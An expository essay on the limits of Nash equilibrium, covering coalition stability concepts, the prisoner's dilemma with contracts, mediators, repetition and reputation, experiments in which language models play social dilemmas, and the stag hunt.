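# Nash equilibrium and its limits: why stability against one player's change leaves room for gains from joint changes

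## What a Nash equilibrium does and does not promise

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each participant depends on what the others do. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics Nobel, Mäler pointed out that a firm won't attract customers by lowering its price if the other major firms do the same. Economists most often apply the concept of Nash equilibrium to such situations, which the mathematician John Nash defined as a doctoral student at Princeton around 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which no participant gains by changing alone.

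The definition does not cover what two or more players could gain by changing together. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another outcome they could have reached. Even an equilibrium that is good for the whole group can give some players a reason to leave it together.

### Nash's condition

Apt (2011), in *Strategic games*, a set of lecture notes, describes a game by its players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The players choose simultaneously. A strategy profile $s$ is a list giving one strategy for each player, and the payoff $u_i(s)$ is a number that measures how good the resulting outcome is for player $i$. It helps to split a profile into player $i$'s own strategy, $s_i$, and the strategies of everyone else, $s_{-i}$. The profile $s$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i'$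 open to that player,

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i}).$$

The left side is player $i$'s payoff when everyone follows the profile. The right side is $i$'s payoff after a unilateral deviation, in which $i$ changes strategy while all the others keep theirs. At an equilibrium no such change increases the player's payoff, although other strategies may do equally well. Because $s_{-i}$ is the same on both sides, the condition covers only changes by one player at a time, not changes by two or more players at once.

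Some games have no equilibrium if each player must pick a single strategy. In matching pennies, two children each show a coin; the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The game does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's ordinary ("pure") strategies, and payoffs are then calculated as expected values. If both children show heads half the time, each expects to break even and neither can do better against the other's mix. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

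The proof builds a rule for revising any profile of mixed strategies. For each player, the rule adds to each pure strategy's probability the amount the player would gain by switching to that strategy while the others kept their mixes, or zero if the switch would not help. It then rescales the player's probabilities to sum to one. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees a profile that the rule leaves unchanged. This profile must be an equilibrium. Each player's mix uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mix as a whole, so that strategy's gain is zero. If any other strategy had a positive gain, rescaling would shrink the zero-gain strategy's probability and change the profile. Every gain is therefore zero, and no player has a profitable switch.

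This proof uses only gains to individual players. It does not compare the group's payoffs at different profiles, so the theorem guarantees that a stable profile exists but guarantees nothing about how good it is.

### Equilibrium and efficiency

The usual standard for judging outcomes for a group is Pareto efficiency, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off; a strict one makes every player better off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. This standard is modest enough that an outcome giving one player nearly everything can meet it, as long as nobody else could gain without that player losing.

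Two small games from Apt's exercises show that an outcome can be a Nash equilibrium without being efficient, or efficient without being a Nash equilibrium. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| Pareto coordination | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (T, L) and (B, R) are equilibria here, but only (T, L) is efficient. At (B, R), both players would prefer (T, L), but a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, the players choose T and L with probability one third each. Each player's expected payoff is then 2/3, which is lower than in either of the other equilibria.

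| Hawk-dove | H | D |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In this game, (D, D) is efficient, since every other cell leaves at least one player with less than 2. It is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to H. The pure equilibria are (H, D) and (D, H), which are also efficient.

The second example in Nash's 1951 paper is a game that combines the two failures. Its only equilibrium gives each player −1, while another pair of strategies, which is not an equilibrium, gives each of them 1. Nash recorded the solution and its value without remarking that both players could do better. The same pattern of payoffs later became famous as the prisoner's dilemma.

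The loss can be large. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a later chapter of Apt's notes, analyzes a game in which each of $n$ players takes a fraction of a shared resource, such as a lake with fish, and earns that fraction multiplied by the fraction of the resource that nobody uses. At the best equilibrium, each player takes $1/(n+1)$ and earns $1/(n+1)^2$. If the players limited their total use to one half and split it equally, each would earn $1/(4n)$. With two players the difference is small, 1/8 compared with 1/9. With 99 players, each would earn 1/396 rather than 1/10,000, about 25 times as much.

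### An equilibrium that any pair can leave

Even an efficient equilibrium can leave room for joint gains. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which each of $n > 1$ players chooses 0 or 1, and the payoffs depend on how many players choose 1.

| Players choosing 1 | Payoff to each who chose 1 | Payoff to each who chose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no such player | 1 |
| Exactly two | 2 | 0 |
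| Any other number | 0 | 0 |

If every player chooses 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If one player then switches to 1, everyone's payoff falls to 0. Nobody gains by changing alone, so the original profile is a Nash equilibrium. But if any two players switch to 1 together, each of them gets 2.

The switch is a strict Pareto improvement when there are only two players, but not when there are three or more, because the players left behind drop from 1 to 0. In a group of ten, the pair gains a total of 2 and the other eight players lose a total of 8. With three or more players, all-zero is Pareto-efficient, since every other outcome gives somebody 0. A search for Pareto improvements would therefore miss the weakness of this equilibrium. Finding it requires checking what the members of each group could gain by switching together.

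### Strong equilibrium and k-resilience

Robert Aumann had supplied a test of this sort in 1959, in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*. Call any non-empty group of players a coalition, including a single player or all of them, and call a change that its members make together, while outsiders keep their strategies, a joint deviation. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restated the idea: a profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition has a joint deviation that raises the payoff of all its members. In symbols, there is no coalition $K$ and no set of alternative strategies $s_K'$ for its members such that

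$$u_i(s_K', s_{-K}) > u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } K,$$

where $s_{-K}$ stands for the strategies of the players outside $K$.

Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because the strong equilibrium condition reduces to Nash's when a coalition has one player. The condition also covers the coalition of all players, which can move to any other profile because there are no outsiders whose strategies are held fixed. If some other profile made every player better off, the original would not be a strong equilibrium, so a strong equilibrium admits no strict Pareto improvement.

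It may still admit a weak one. The fourth example in Nash's paper is a game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

No player can ever gain by changing alone, so all four cells are Nash equilibria, even (b, β), where both players get 0. Aumann's test removes (b, β), because both gain by moving to (a, α). It does not remove (a, β), where the column player already has the highest payoff in the game. No coalition that includes the column player can make every member strictly better off, and the row player cannot gain alone. Yet the column player could switch to α and raise the row player's payoff from 0 to 1 without lowering their own. Excluding such cases requires also counting weak joint gains, in which at least one member gains and none loses.

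In many games, no profile is stable against every coalition, so Nash's existence theorem has no counterpart for strong equilibria. *Alternative Concepts*, another chapter of the same notes, observes that the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is not strong, because both players gain if they change together. Since a strong equilibrium must also be a Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium.

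A middle course is to limit the size of the coalitions. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) argue for this in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* on the grounds that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. A $k$-resilient equilibrium passes Aumann's test for coalitions of up to $k$ players. Nash equilibrium is the case $k = 1$, and in strong equilibrium $k$ equals the number of players. All-zero in Halpern's game is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) applies the same limit to several other types of equilibrium.

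Abraham and colleagues also define a stricter variant, strong $k$-resilience, which excludes any joint deviation from which even one member gains, whatever happens to the others. This matters in a network where an attacker has hijacked several machines, so that one player in effect moves for many. Halpern's game shows how the variant differs from strong equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob choose 1 while everyone else, including Carol, chooses 0. This profile is a strong equilibrium because Ann and Bob already have the maximum, and the others cannot improve on 0 without one of them. But if Bob switched to 0 and Carol to 1, Carol would go from 0 to 2 and Bob from 2 to 0. Bob would never agree to that, but Carol would not need his agreement if she controlled his machine.

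What a coalition can achieve also depends on what its members can tell each other. Abraham and colleagues construct a four-player game in which some players have private information. One strategy profile in this game is stable against every coalition of three whose members can only agree on a plan beforehand. It is no longer stable if a member can pass on what he knows before the others act.

All of these definitions keep the outsiders' strategies fixed, although rival firms, for example, may well react to a cartel. Aumann partly addressed this by studying games that the same players repeat without end. In a repeated game, a strategy can include responses to earlier moves, so outsiders can react to a breach without changing their strategies. Aumann reports the resulting theorem that the payoffs at strong equilibria of the repeated game are the same as the payoffs, in a single play, at which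 outsiders can prevent any coalition from raising the payoffs of all its members.

### Agreements that bind and agreements that hold by themselves

Nash deliberately left coalitions out of his theory of non-cooperative games. The earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had treated games of more than two players as a study of the coalitions that might form. Nash instead assumed an "absence of coalitions", with each participant acting without collaborating or communicating with the others. For cooperative games, he supposed that an umpire enforces whatever the coalitions agree. At a Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Harsanyi said that only players in a cooperative game can bind themselves through enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives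 legally enforceable contracts as an example of what makes an agreement binding.

Nash's restriction to changes by single players is plainly right for some settings. His dissertation offered what he called a mass-action interpretation, which Jörgen Weibull presented at the same seminar. In this interpretation, each position in the game has a large population, and one member of each is drawn at random to play. The participants need not understand the game; they learn from experience which strategies work well. Nash specified "no collaboration between individuals playing in different positions of the game", and strangers drawn at random for one round have hardly any opportunity to collaborate.

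The harder case is when players can talk but have no court or umpire to enforce an agreement. Any agreement they reach must be self-enforcing, meaning that the parties have reason to keep it on their own. Catonini (2019), in *Self enforcing Agreements*, calls it well known that in games with a single round of simultaneous moves, the Nash equilibria are exactly the profiles that players can carry out after a non-binding agreement. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, argue that Nash's condition is necessary but not sufficient for an agreement to be self-enforcing, because a group that is free to discuss its strategies may find a plausible deviation that benefits all its members.

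The disagreement is about who might break the agreement. If the only risk is that one player defects alone, Nash's condition is enough. But players who could negotiate one agreement can presumably negotiate another, so deviations by pairs and larger groups matter too. Moreno and Wooders (1996) object that strong equilibrium is too demanding, because it counts a joint deviation even when the deviators would then betray each other. Coalition-proof equilibrium, proposed by Bernheim and colleagues, ignores such deviations. Even so, everyone choosing 0 in Halpern's game is not coalition-proof. If two players agree to choose 1, either one who backs out gets 0 instead of 2, so their agreement is self-enforcing.

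### Coordination as a move in the game

Defenders of Nash's concept can reply that the game has been described incompletely, because any way players have of coordinating should be listed among their strategies. Nash himself suggested modeling the negotiation before play, so that its steps "become moves in a larger non-cooperative game", and then looking for the equilibria of that game. Game theorists call this Nash's program. According to Harsanyi's account in Kuhn and colleagues, Nash's papers at first led researchers to develop cooperative and non-cooperative theory as separate subjects, but the program later helped cause a shift towards non-cooperative models in the 1970s.

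Halpern's game with three players can be extended with a first stage in which Ann may offer Bob an enforceable contract that commits both to choosing 1. Suppose that all three choose 0 without a contract, and that Carol still chooses 0 with one. If Ann makes the offer, Bob gets 2 by accepting and 1 by declining, so he accepts. Ann can foresee this, so she makes the offer. The joint deviation in the original game has become two individual decisions, which an analysis of one player at a time can now capture.

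The outcome depends on how the added stage works, however. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which Bob plans to refuse any offer and Ann therefore makes none. Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, eliminates it, because refusing would not be in Bob's interest if an offer came. But if Ann and Bob must sign at the same moment and the contract needs both signatures, the original difficulty returns. It is an equilibrium for neither to sign, since one signature achieves nothing, and Selten's refinement does not remove it.

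The reply is sound as a principle of modelling, but it does not remove the difficulty. Nash explicitly said the task was to find a "suitable, and convincing" model of the negotiation, and for many groups nobody knows who can talk to whom, in what order, or with what power to commit. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the argument that side payments and threats belong in the payoffs of the game, but answer that it is sometimes more convenient to work directly with a stricter equilibrium concept. When the channels between players are unknown, that approach seems more prudent, because a profile that withstands every coalition of a given size does so regardless of which players turn out to be able to make a deal.

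## The prisoner's dilemma: a joint gain that neither player will uphold alone

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Game theorists use the name for any two-player game with the same ranking of payoffs. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D):

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
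| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns one more point in both cases, so D is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. The same holds for the column player.

Randomising does not help. If the row player cooperates with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, the row player's expected payoff is

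$$1 + 2q - p.$$

Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The row player controls only $p$ and does best by setting it to zero, and the column player likewise sets $q$ to zero. So (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium. If both players switched to C, each would lose 1 through their own choice and gain 2 through the other's, and both payoffs would rise from 1 to 2.

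### Why no strong equilibrium exists

The game has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by moving together from (D, D) to (C, C), and at any other profile at least one player would gain by switching to D alone.

*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that even correlated strategies, in which players base their actions on a shared random signal, cannot be stable against both individual and joint changes. A player who is ever supposed to cooperate gains by defecting instead. The only plan without this weakness is for both players to defect every time, but then both would gain by switching to cooperation together.

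Since no plan removes every coalition's incentive to deviate, Liu and colleagues look for the plan that minimizes the largest incentive, measured by the average gain per member. In the matrix above, that minimum is half a point. Let $p$ and $q$ now be the overall probabilities with which the plan tells the first and second players to cooperate. By always defecting, the first player alone can gain $p$, and the second alone can gain $q$. By always cooperating, the pair can gain an average of $1 - (p+q)/2$. If $p$ and $q$ are both below one half, the pair's average gain is above one half; otherwise at least one player can gain one half or more alone. The minimum is reached when each player cooperates half the time.

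### Whether a joint move counts if both players would break it

The proof rejects (D, D) because the pair could move together to (C, C). Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue that this possibility should not undermine (D, D), because either player could gain by defecting from an agreement on (C, C). Their version of the game subtracts one point from every payoff, which makes no strategic difference.

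Their definition starts with single players and works up to larger coalitions. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing, because there is no smaller group within the coalition that could deviate further. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that group's members. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair's move to (C, C) fails this test, since one player can then defect and get 3 instead of 2. (D, D) is therefore coalition-proof, although it is not strong. Moreno and Wooders prove more generally that if repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves a single equilibrium, that equilibrium is coalition-proof.

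The two tests suit different circumstances. Aumann first defined his acceptable points for cooperative games, in which players can bind themselves. A later betrayal is then impossible, and the move to (C, C) is a real option. If players can only talk, the objection seems right, and we should expect (D, D) from players who care only about the payoffs in the matrix. Although (D, D) is coalition-proof, both players would still gain from moving to (C, C), and each would be willing to give up part of that gain for something that held them both to it.

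Real people often cooperate anyway. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2014) takes this as a reason to drop the assumption that players always make a best response, and proposes an equilibrium concept meant to predict cooperation. A more conservative explanation is that the payoffs are incomplete. A player who dislikes betraying someone values (D, C) at less than 3, and so may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither explanation helps players who care only about the listed payoffs, who will cooperate only if something about the situation changes.

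### Contracts

Suppose the players sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperating partner pays that partner 2. The payment moves points from one player to the other without creating any:

| With the contract | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator now gets 2 and a defector gets 1, whatever the other player does. C is dominant and (C, C) is the only equilibrium, so neither player ever has to pay. More generally, if the payment is $t$, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and $3 - t$ by defecting, while a player facing a defector gets $t$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases exactly when $t > 1$.

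(C, C) is now also a strong equilibrium. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and no joint change makes both better off, because their payoffs never add up to more than 4.

Whether payments bring about cooperation depends partly on how the players commit to them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of cooperation among language models, cites a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can promise them unilaterally. In later designs, a contract takes effect only after the players have accepted it. Contracts also require something that players can transfer and value alike, such as money, whereas an heirloom may be worth far less to the recipient than to the giver.

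### Mediators

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators as a way to obtain stability against coalitions in games that lack it. A mediator is a third party to whom players may delegate their choice of action. It cannot force anyone to delegate, and it announces in advance what it will do in each case. Suppose it plays C for both players if both delegate, and D for a player who delegates alone:

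| | Delegate | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates. It is always better than cooperating directly. If both players delegate, each gets 2, and a player who withdraws alone gets at most 1. No other outcome gives both players more than 2, so mutual delegation is also a strong equilibrium.

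The arrangement depends on the mediator playing D when only one player delegates. If it played C in that case as well, delegating would be another way of cooperating, and the other player would gain by defecting.

A mediator must also give each player a reason to delegate, which maximising the total payoff may not do. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this with learning programs in an asymmetric version of the dilemma. A mediator that only maximised the combined payoff sacrificed the second player's interests. That player therefore had reason to defect, and the programs ended up in mutual defection, just as they did with no mediator. A mediator constrained to respect each player's incentives did much better.

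### Repetition

Aumann explains in *Repeated Games* that if one player deviates, the others may be able to penalise that player in every later play. This can produce seemingly cooperative behavior without enforceable contracts.

Suppose that both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, so that a point in the next round is worth $\delta$ points now. It can also stand for the probability that another round takes place. A player who keeps cooperating gets

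$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round:

$$3 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if $2 \ge 3(1-\delta) + \delta$, which simplifies to $\delta \ge 1/2$. At $\delta = 0.8$, cooperation is worth 10 and defection is worth 7.

This works only if the players do not know which round is the last. In a known final round, nobody can be punished later, so both players defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

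If $\delta \ge 1/2$, permanent punishment gives the repeated game a strong equilibrium even though a single round has none. Neither player can gain by defecting alone, and they cannot both do better than a payoff of 2 each in every round. But if somebody does defect, both players would then be better off agreeing to cooperate again, and if they expect to do that, the threat of permanent punishment no longer deters defection. Selten's refinement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, does not rule out such a threat because it considers changes by only one player at a time, and neither player gains by forgiving alone.

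### Reputation

When partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Future partners can still respond if they see records of past play. Tewolde and colleagues use a rule in which every player starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against someone in good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. A player who defects against a partner in good standing gains one point immediately, but can then get at most 1 from each later partner instead of 2. The threshold is therefore the same as in repeated play with a fixed partner, $\delta \ge 1/2$.

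Players need more information than a list of each player's own actions to follow the rule. If Ann sees that Bob defected in the last round, she has to know whether his partner deserved it, which depends on what that partner had done earlier and to whom. Otherwise, Ann might punish Bob for enforcing the rule, and players would hesitate to enforce it.

### Where mutual defection remains an equilibrium

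Of the four devices, only a contract already in force rules out mutual defection. If the contract still needs both signatures, it is an equilibrium for neither player to sign, and both then defect. With the mediator, it is also an equilibrium for both players to defect directly, because a player who delegates alone still gets 1. Under repetition, a player whose partner always defects can only lose by cooperating. The same is true under reputation if everyone ignores the records.

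However, these equilibria are more fragile than (D, D) in the original game. Two players who both defect can agree to delegate to the mediator, to sign the contract, or, if $\delta \ge 1/2$, to adopt permanent punishment. Each agreement is self-enforcing because neither player will then want to back out, so mutual defection now fails Moreno and Wooders's test as well as Aumann's. The players must still coordinate to make the move together.

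Theorem 1 in Tewolde and colleagues' paper generalizes the positive result. In any one-round game, if a list of actions $a$ gives every player a higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium $s^*$, then a contract or a mediator lets the players obtain the payoffs of $a$ in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition, or reputation with full records, also allows this if another round is likely enough.

In each proof, the players play $a$ and fall back on $s^*$ if anyone deviates. The mediator plays $a$ if everyone delegates, and plays $s^*$ for the delegators if someone does not. Under the contract, each player who follows $a$ collects a payment from every other player, and each payment is larger than anyone could gain by switching. If everyone follows $a$, the payments cancel out. For repeated games, such results are called folk theorems.

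The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study, under all of their mechanisms.

### The CoopEval experiments

To see what players do in practice, Tewolde and colleagues had language models play four games with and without the devices. One was the prisoner's dilemma with exactly the payoffs above. The others were these:

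- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting leads step by step to a price of 2, although both would earn more at 5.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put one point into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each contributor gets back only half a point of their own contribution. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5; if none do, each keeps 1.
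- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust a further $4 to a business that quadruples its money, while the owner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, one with reasoning enabled and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. They ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

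Under repetition and reputation, models saw the last three rounds and had an 80 percent chance of another round, which is enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if punishment lasted only three rounds, a defector would gain 1 point and then lose $0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952$ points on average. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use. Each player could then decide whether to delegate to the mediator, while a contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

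Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models, most of them newer, in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and also found that all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

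The next table gives average payoffs when all six models are equally common. The first column of results averages over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column gives points in the prisoner's dilemma alone, where universal defection yields 1 point and full cooperation yields 2.

| Device | Score across four games | Points in the prisoner's dilemma |
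|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 1.097 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.227 | 1.358 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | 1.407 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 1.770 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.833 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 1.843 |

All the devices helped, but the results differed widely between games. On a common scale from 0 to 1, repetition scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.89 in the trust game, but only 0.33 in the public goods game and 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma. Contracts scored above 0.7 in all four. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts scored similarly.

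An advantage of contracts and mediation was that one good proposal could serve everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

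But some contracts were lopsided. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would get from full cooperation, because payments from other players can push a player's score above 1. Claude averaged only 0.557. In the public goods game, it earned less than it would have under universal defection, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

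### When partners change

Cooperation fell when the models kept changing partners. The average score dropped from 0.587 when they played the same partner repeatedly to 0.321 when they could see a new partner's own record, and to 0.227 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the traveler's dilemma, the models scored below 0.04 in both of these reputation conditions.

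The second drop goes against the theory, in which the fuller record makes punishment credible. Earnings in the prisoner's dilemma also went against it when models saw only the partner's own record. They earned an average of 1.536 points when the chance of another round was 70 percent and 1.321 when it was 90 percent, although a longer future should make cooperation easier to sustain. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. This suggests that they were not following anything like the rule of good standing.

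Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the devices differ in how easy they are to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas an agent given a record of past play must work out what the history predicts and how to respond. This fits the models' written reasoning, where uncertainty about other players' intentions came up far more often under reputation than under any other device.

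Models can respond to reputation in other settings. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 61.9 percent of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5 percent with partners of bad reputation. How the partner played had a much larger effect, with the models cooperating 91.2 percent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones.

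People also cooperate less when their partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human cooperation fell from 56.1 percent with fixed partners to 28.5 percent with shuffled ones. Most of the language models in that comparison showed no such fall. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 percent. Defection evidently varies among language models, and results from one set of models and instructions may not apply to another.

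### Selection for payoff

In a real market for software agents, users would probably copy or choose the agents that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, they increased the share of the models that did well against the current population.

| Device | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
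| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a device, a cooperator gives away more than it keeps, so selection eliminated GPT-4o and most of the remaining cooperation. With a device, models that failed to cooperate lost points and became rare, which made cooperation safer for the rest. The change was largest under repetition, which needs no contract or mediator. The simulation did not cover reputation, because results under reputation depend on the whole changing group of partners rather than on fixed match-ups.

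Doing well in a mixed population did not guarantee surviving selection. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen went from the second-highest payoff at the start to the second-lowest at the end.

These figures are encouraging, but selection was limited to six existing models. Nobody introduced an agent designed to exploit the others, so the scores near 1 do not show that cooperation would withstand such an agent. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to future work.

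### What the ranking depends on

The ranking applies to particular versions of the four devices. Tewolde notes that contracts and mediation may have succeeded partly because players could propose and vote on designs. The reputation systems gave players no comparable way to agree on a norm for judging one another's records. A reputation system that labelled each player as good or bad might do better.

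The instructions probably mattered too. Every model in CoopEval was told to maximise its own points, which is right for testing the theory, but users might give other instructions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models wrote with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated less than 3 percent of the time against any opponent, while its cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41 percent of the time.

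Each combination was run only three times, so individual match-ups are also too noisy to interpret. Tewolde and colleagues rely on totals across many of them. The models' good results in the prisoner's dilemma may partly reflect how often the game appears in their training data.

Finally, a high score means only that the players did well. In the traveler's dilemma, the two sellers cooperate fully when both charge 5 instead of 2. The payoffs leave out the customers, who would be better off if the sellers kept undercutting each other.

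## The stag hunt: a better equilibrium that players can reach only together

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain from mutual cooperation, but neither would keep to it. Players in a stag hunt would keep to the better outcome once they reached it, but it is hard to reach because a player who switches alone loses badly.

The name goes back to an example that Jean-Jacques Rousseau published in 1755. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them take part, while each can catch rabbits alone. Aumann analyzed a two-player version in a 1990 chapter called *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. In his matrix, A can stand for hunting rabbits and B for hunting the stag:

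| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

If the column player chooses A, the row player gets 7 from A and 0 from B. If the column player chooses B, the row player gets 8 from A and 9 from B. Each player does best by matching the other, so both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. At (A, A), a player who switches from A to B alone drops from 7 to 0, but if both switch, each gets 9.

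(B, B) is a strong equilibrium because 9 is the highest payoff in the game. (A, A) is not, because both players gain by moving together to (B, B). Unlike the corresponding move in the prisoner's dilemma, this move is self-enforcing, since a player who backs out of (B, B) gets 8 instead of 9. So (A, A) is not coalition-proof either. Both tests favor (B, B), but neither accounts for how confident a player can be that the other will also move.

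### How sure a player has to be

Suppose the row player thinks that the other will choose B with probability $q$. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{A: } 7(1-q) + 8q = 7 + q, \qquad \text{B: } 9q.$$

B is better only if $9q > 7 + q$, which means $q > 7/8$. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the other will hunt the stag should hunt rabbits, because the expected payoff is 7.8 rather than 7.2. At exactly 7/8 the two choices have the same expected payoff, so there is a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses B with that probability.

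John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of choosing between equilibria like these. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, as (B, B) does here. Risk dominance instead favors the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two choices, it selects the choice that does better against an opponent equally likely to make either choice. Against such an opponent, A earns 7.5 on average and B earns 4.5, so (A, A) is risk-dominant.

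A finer measure is the size of the stag's "basin of attraction", the largest probability of the other player hunting rabbits at which hunting the stag is still a best choice. It depends on how much a player loses by leaving each equilibrium while the other player stays. The loss is 1 at (B, B) and 7 at (A, A), so the basin is $1/(1+7) = 1/8$. The stag is risk-dominant when its basin exceeds one half.

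Neither criterion reliably predicts what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played stag hunts with changing partners and no communication. In versions where hunting stag was not risk-dominant, the share who hunted stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others.

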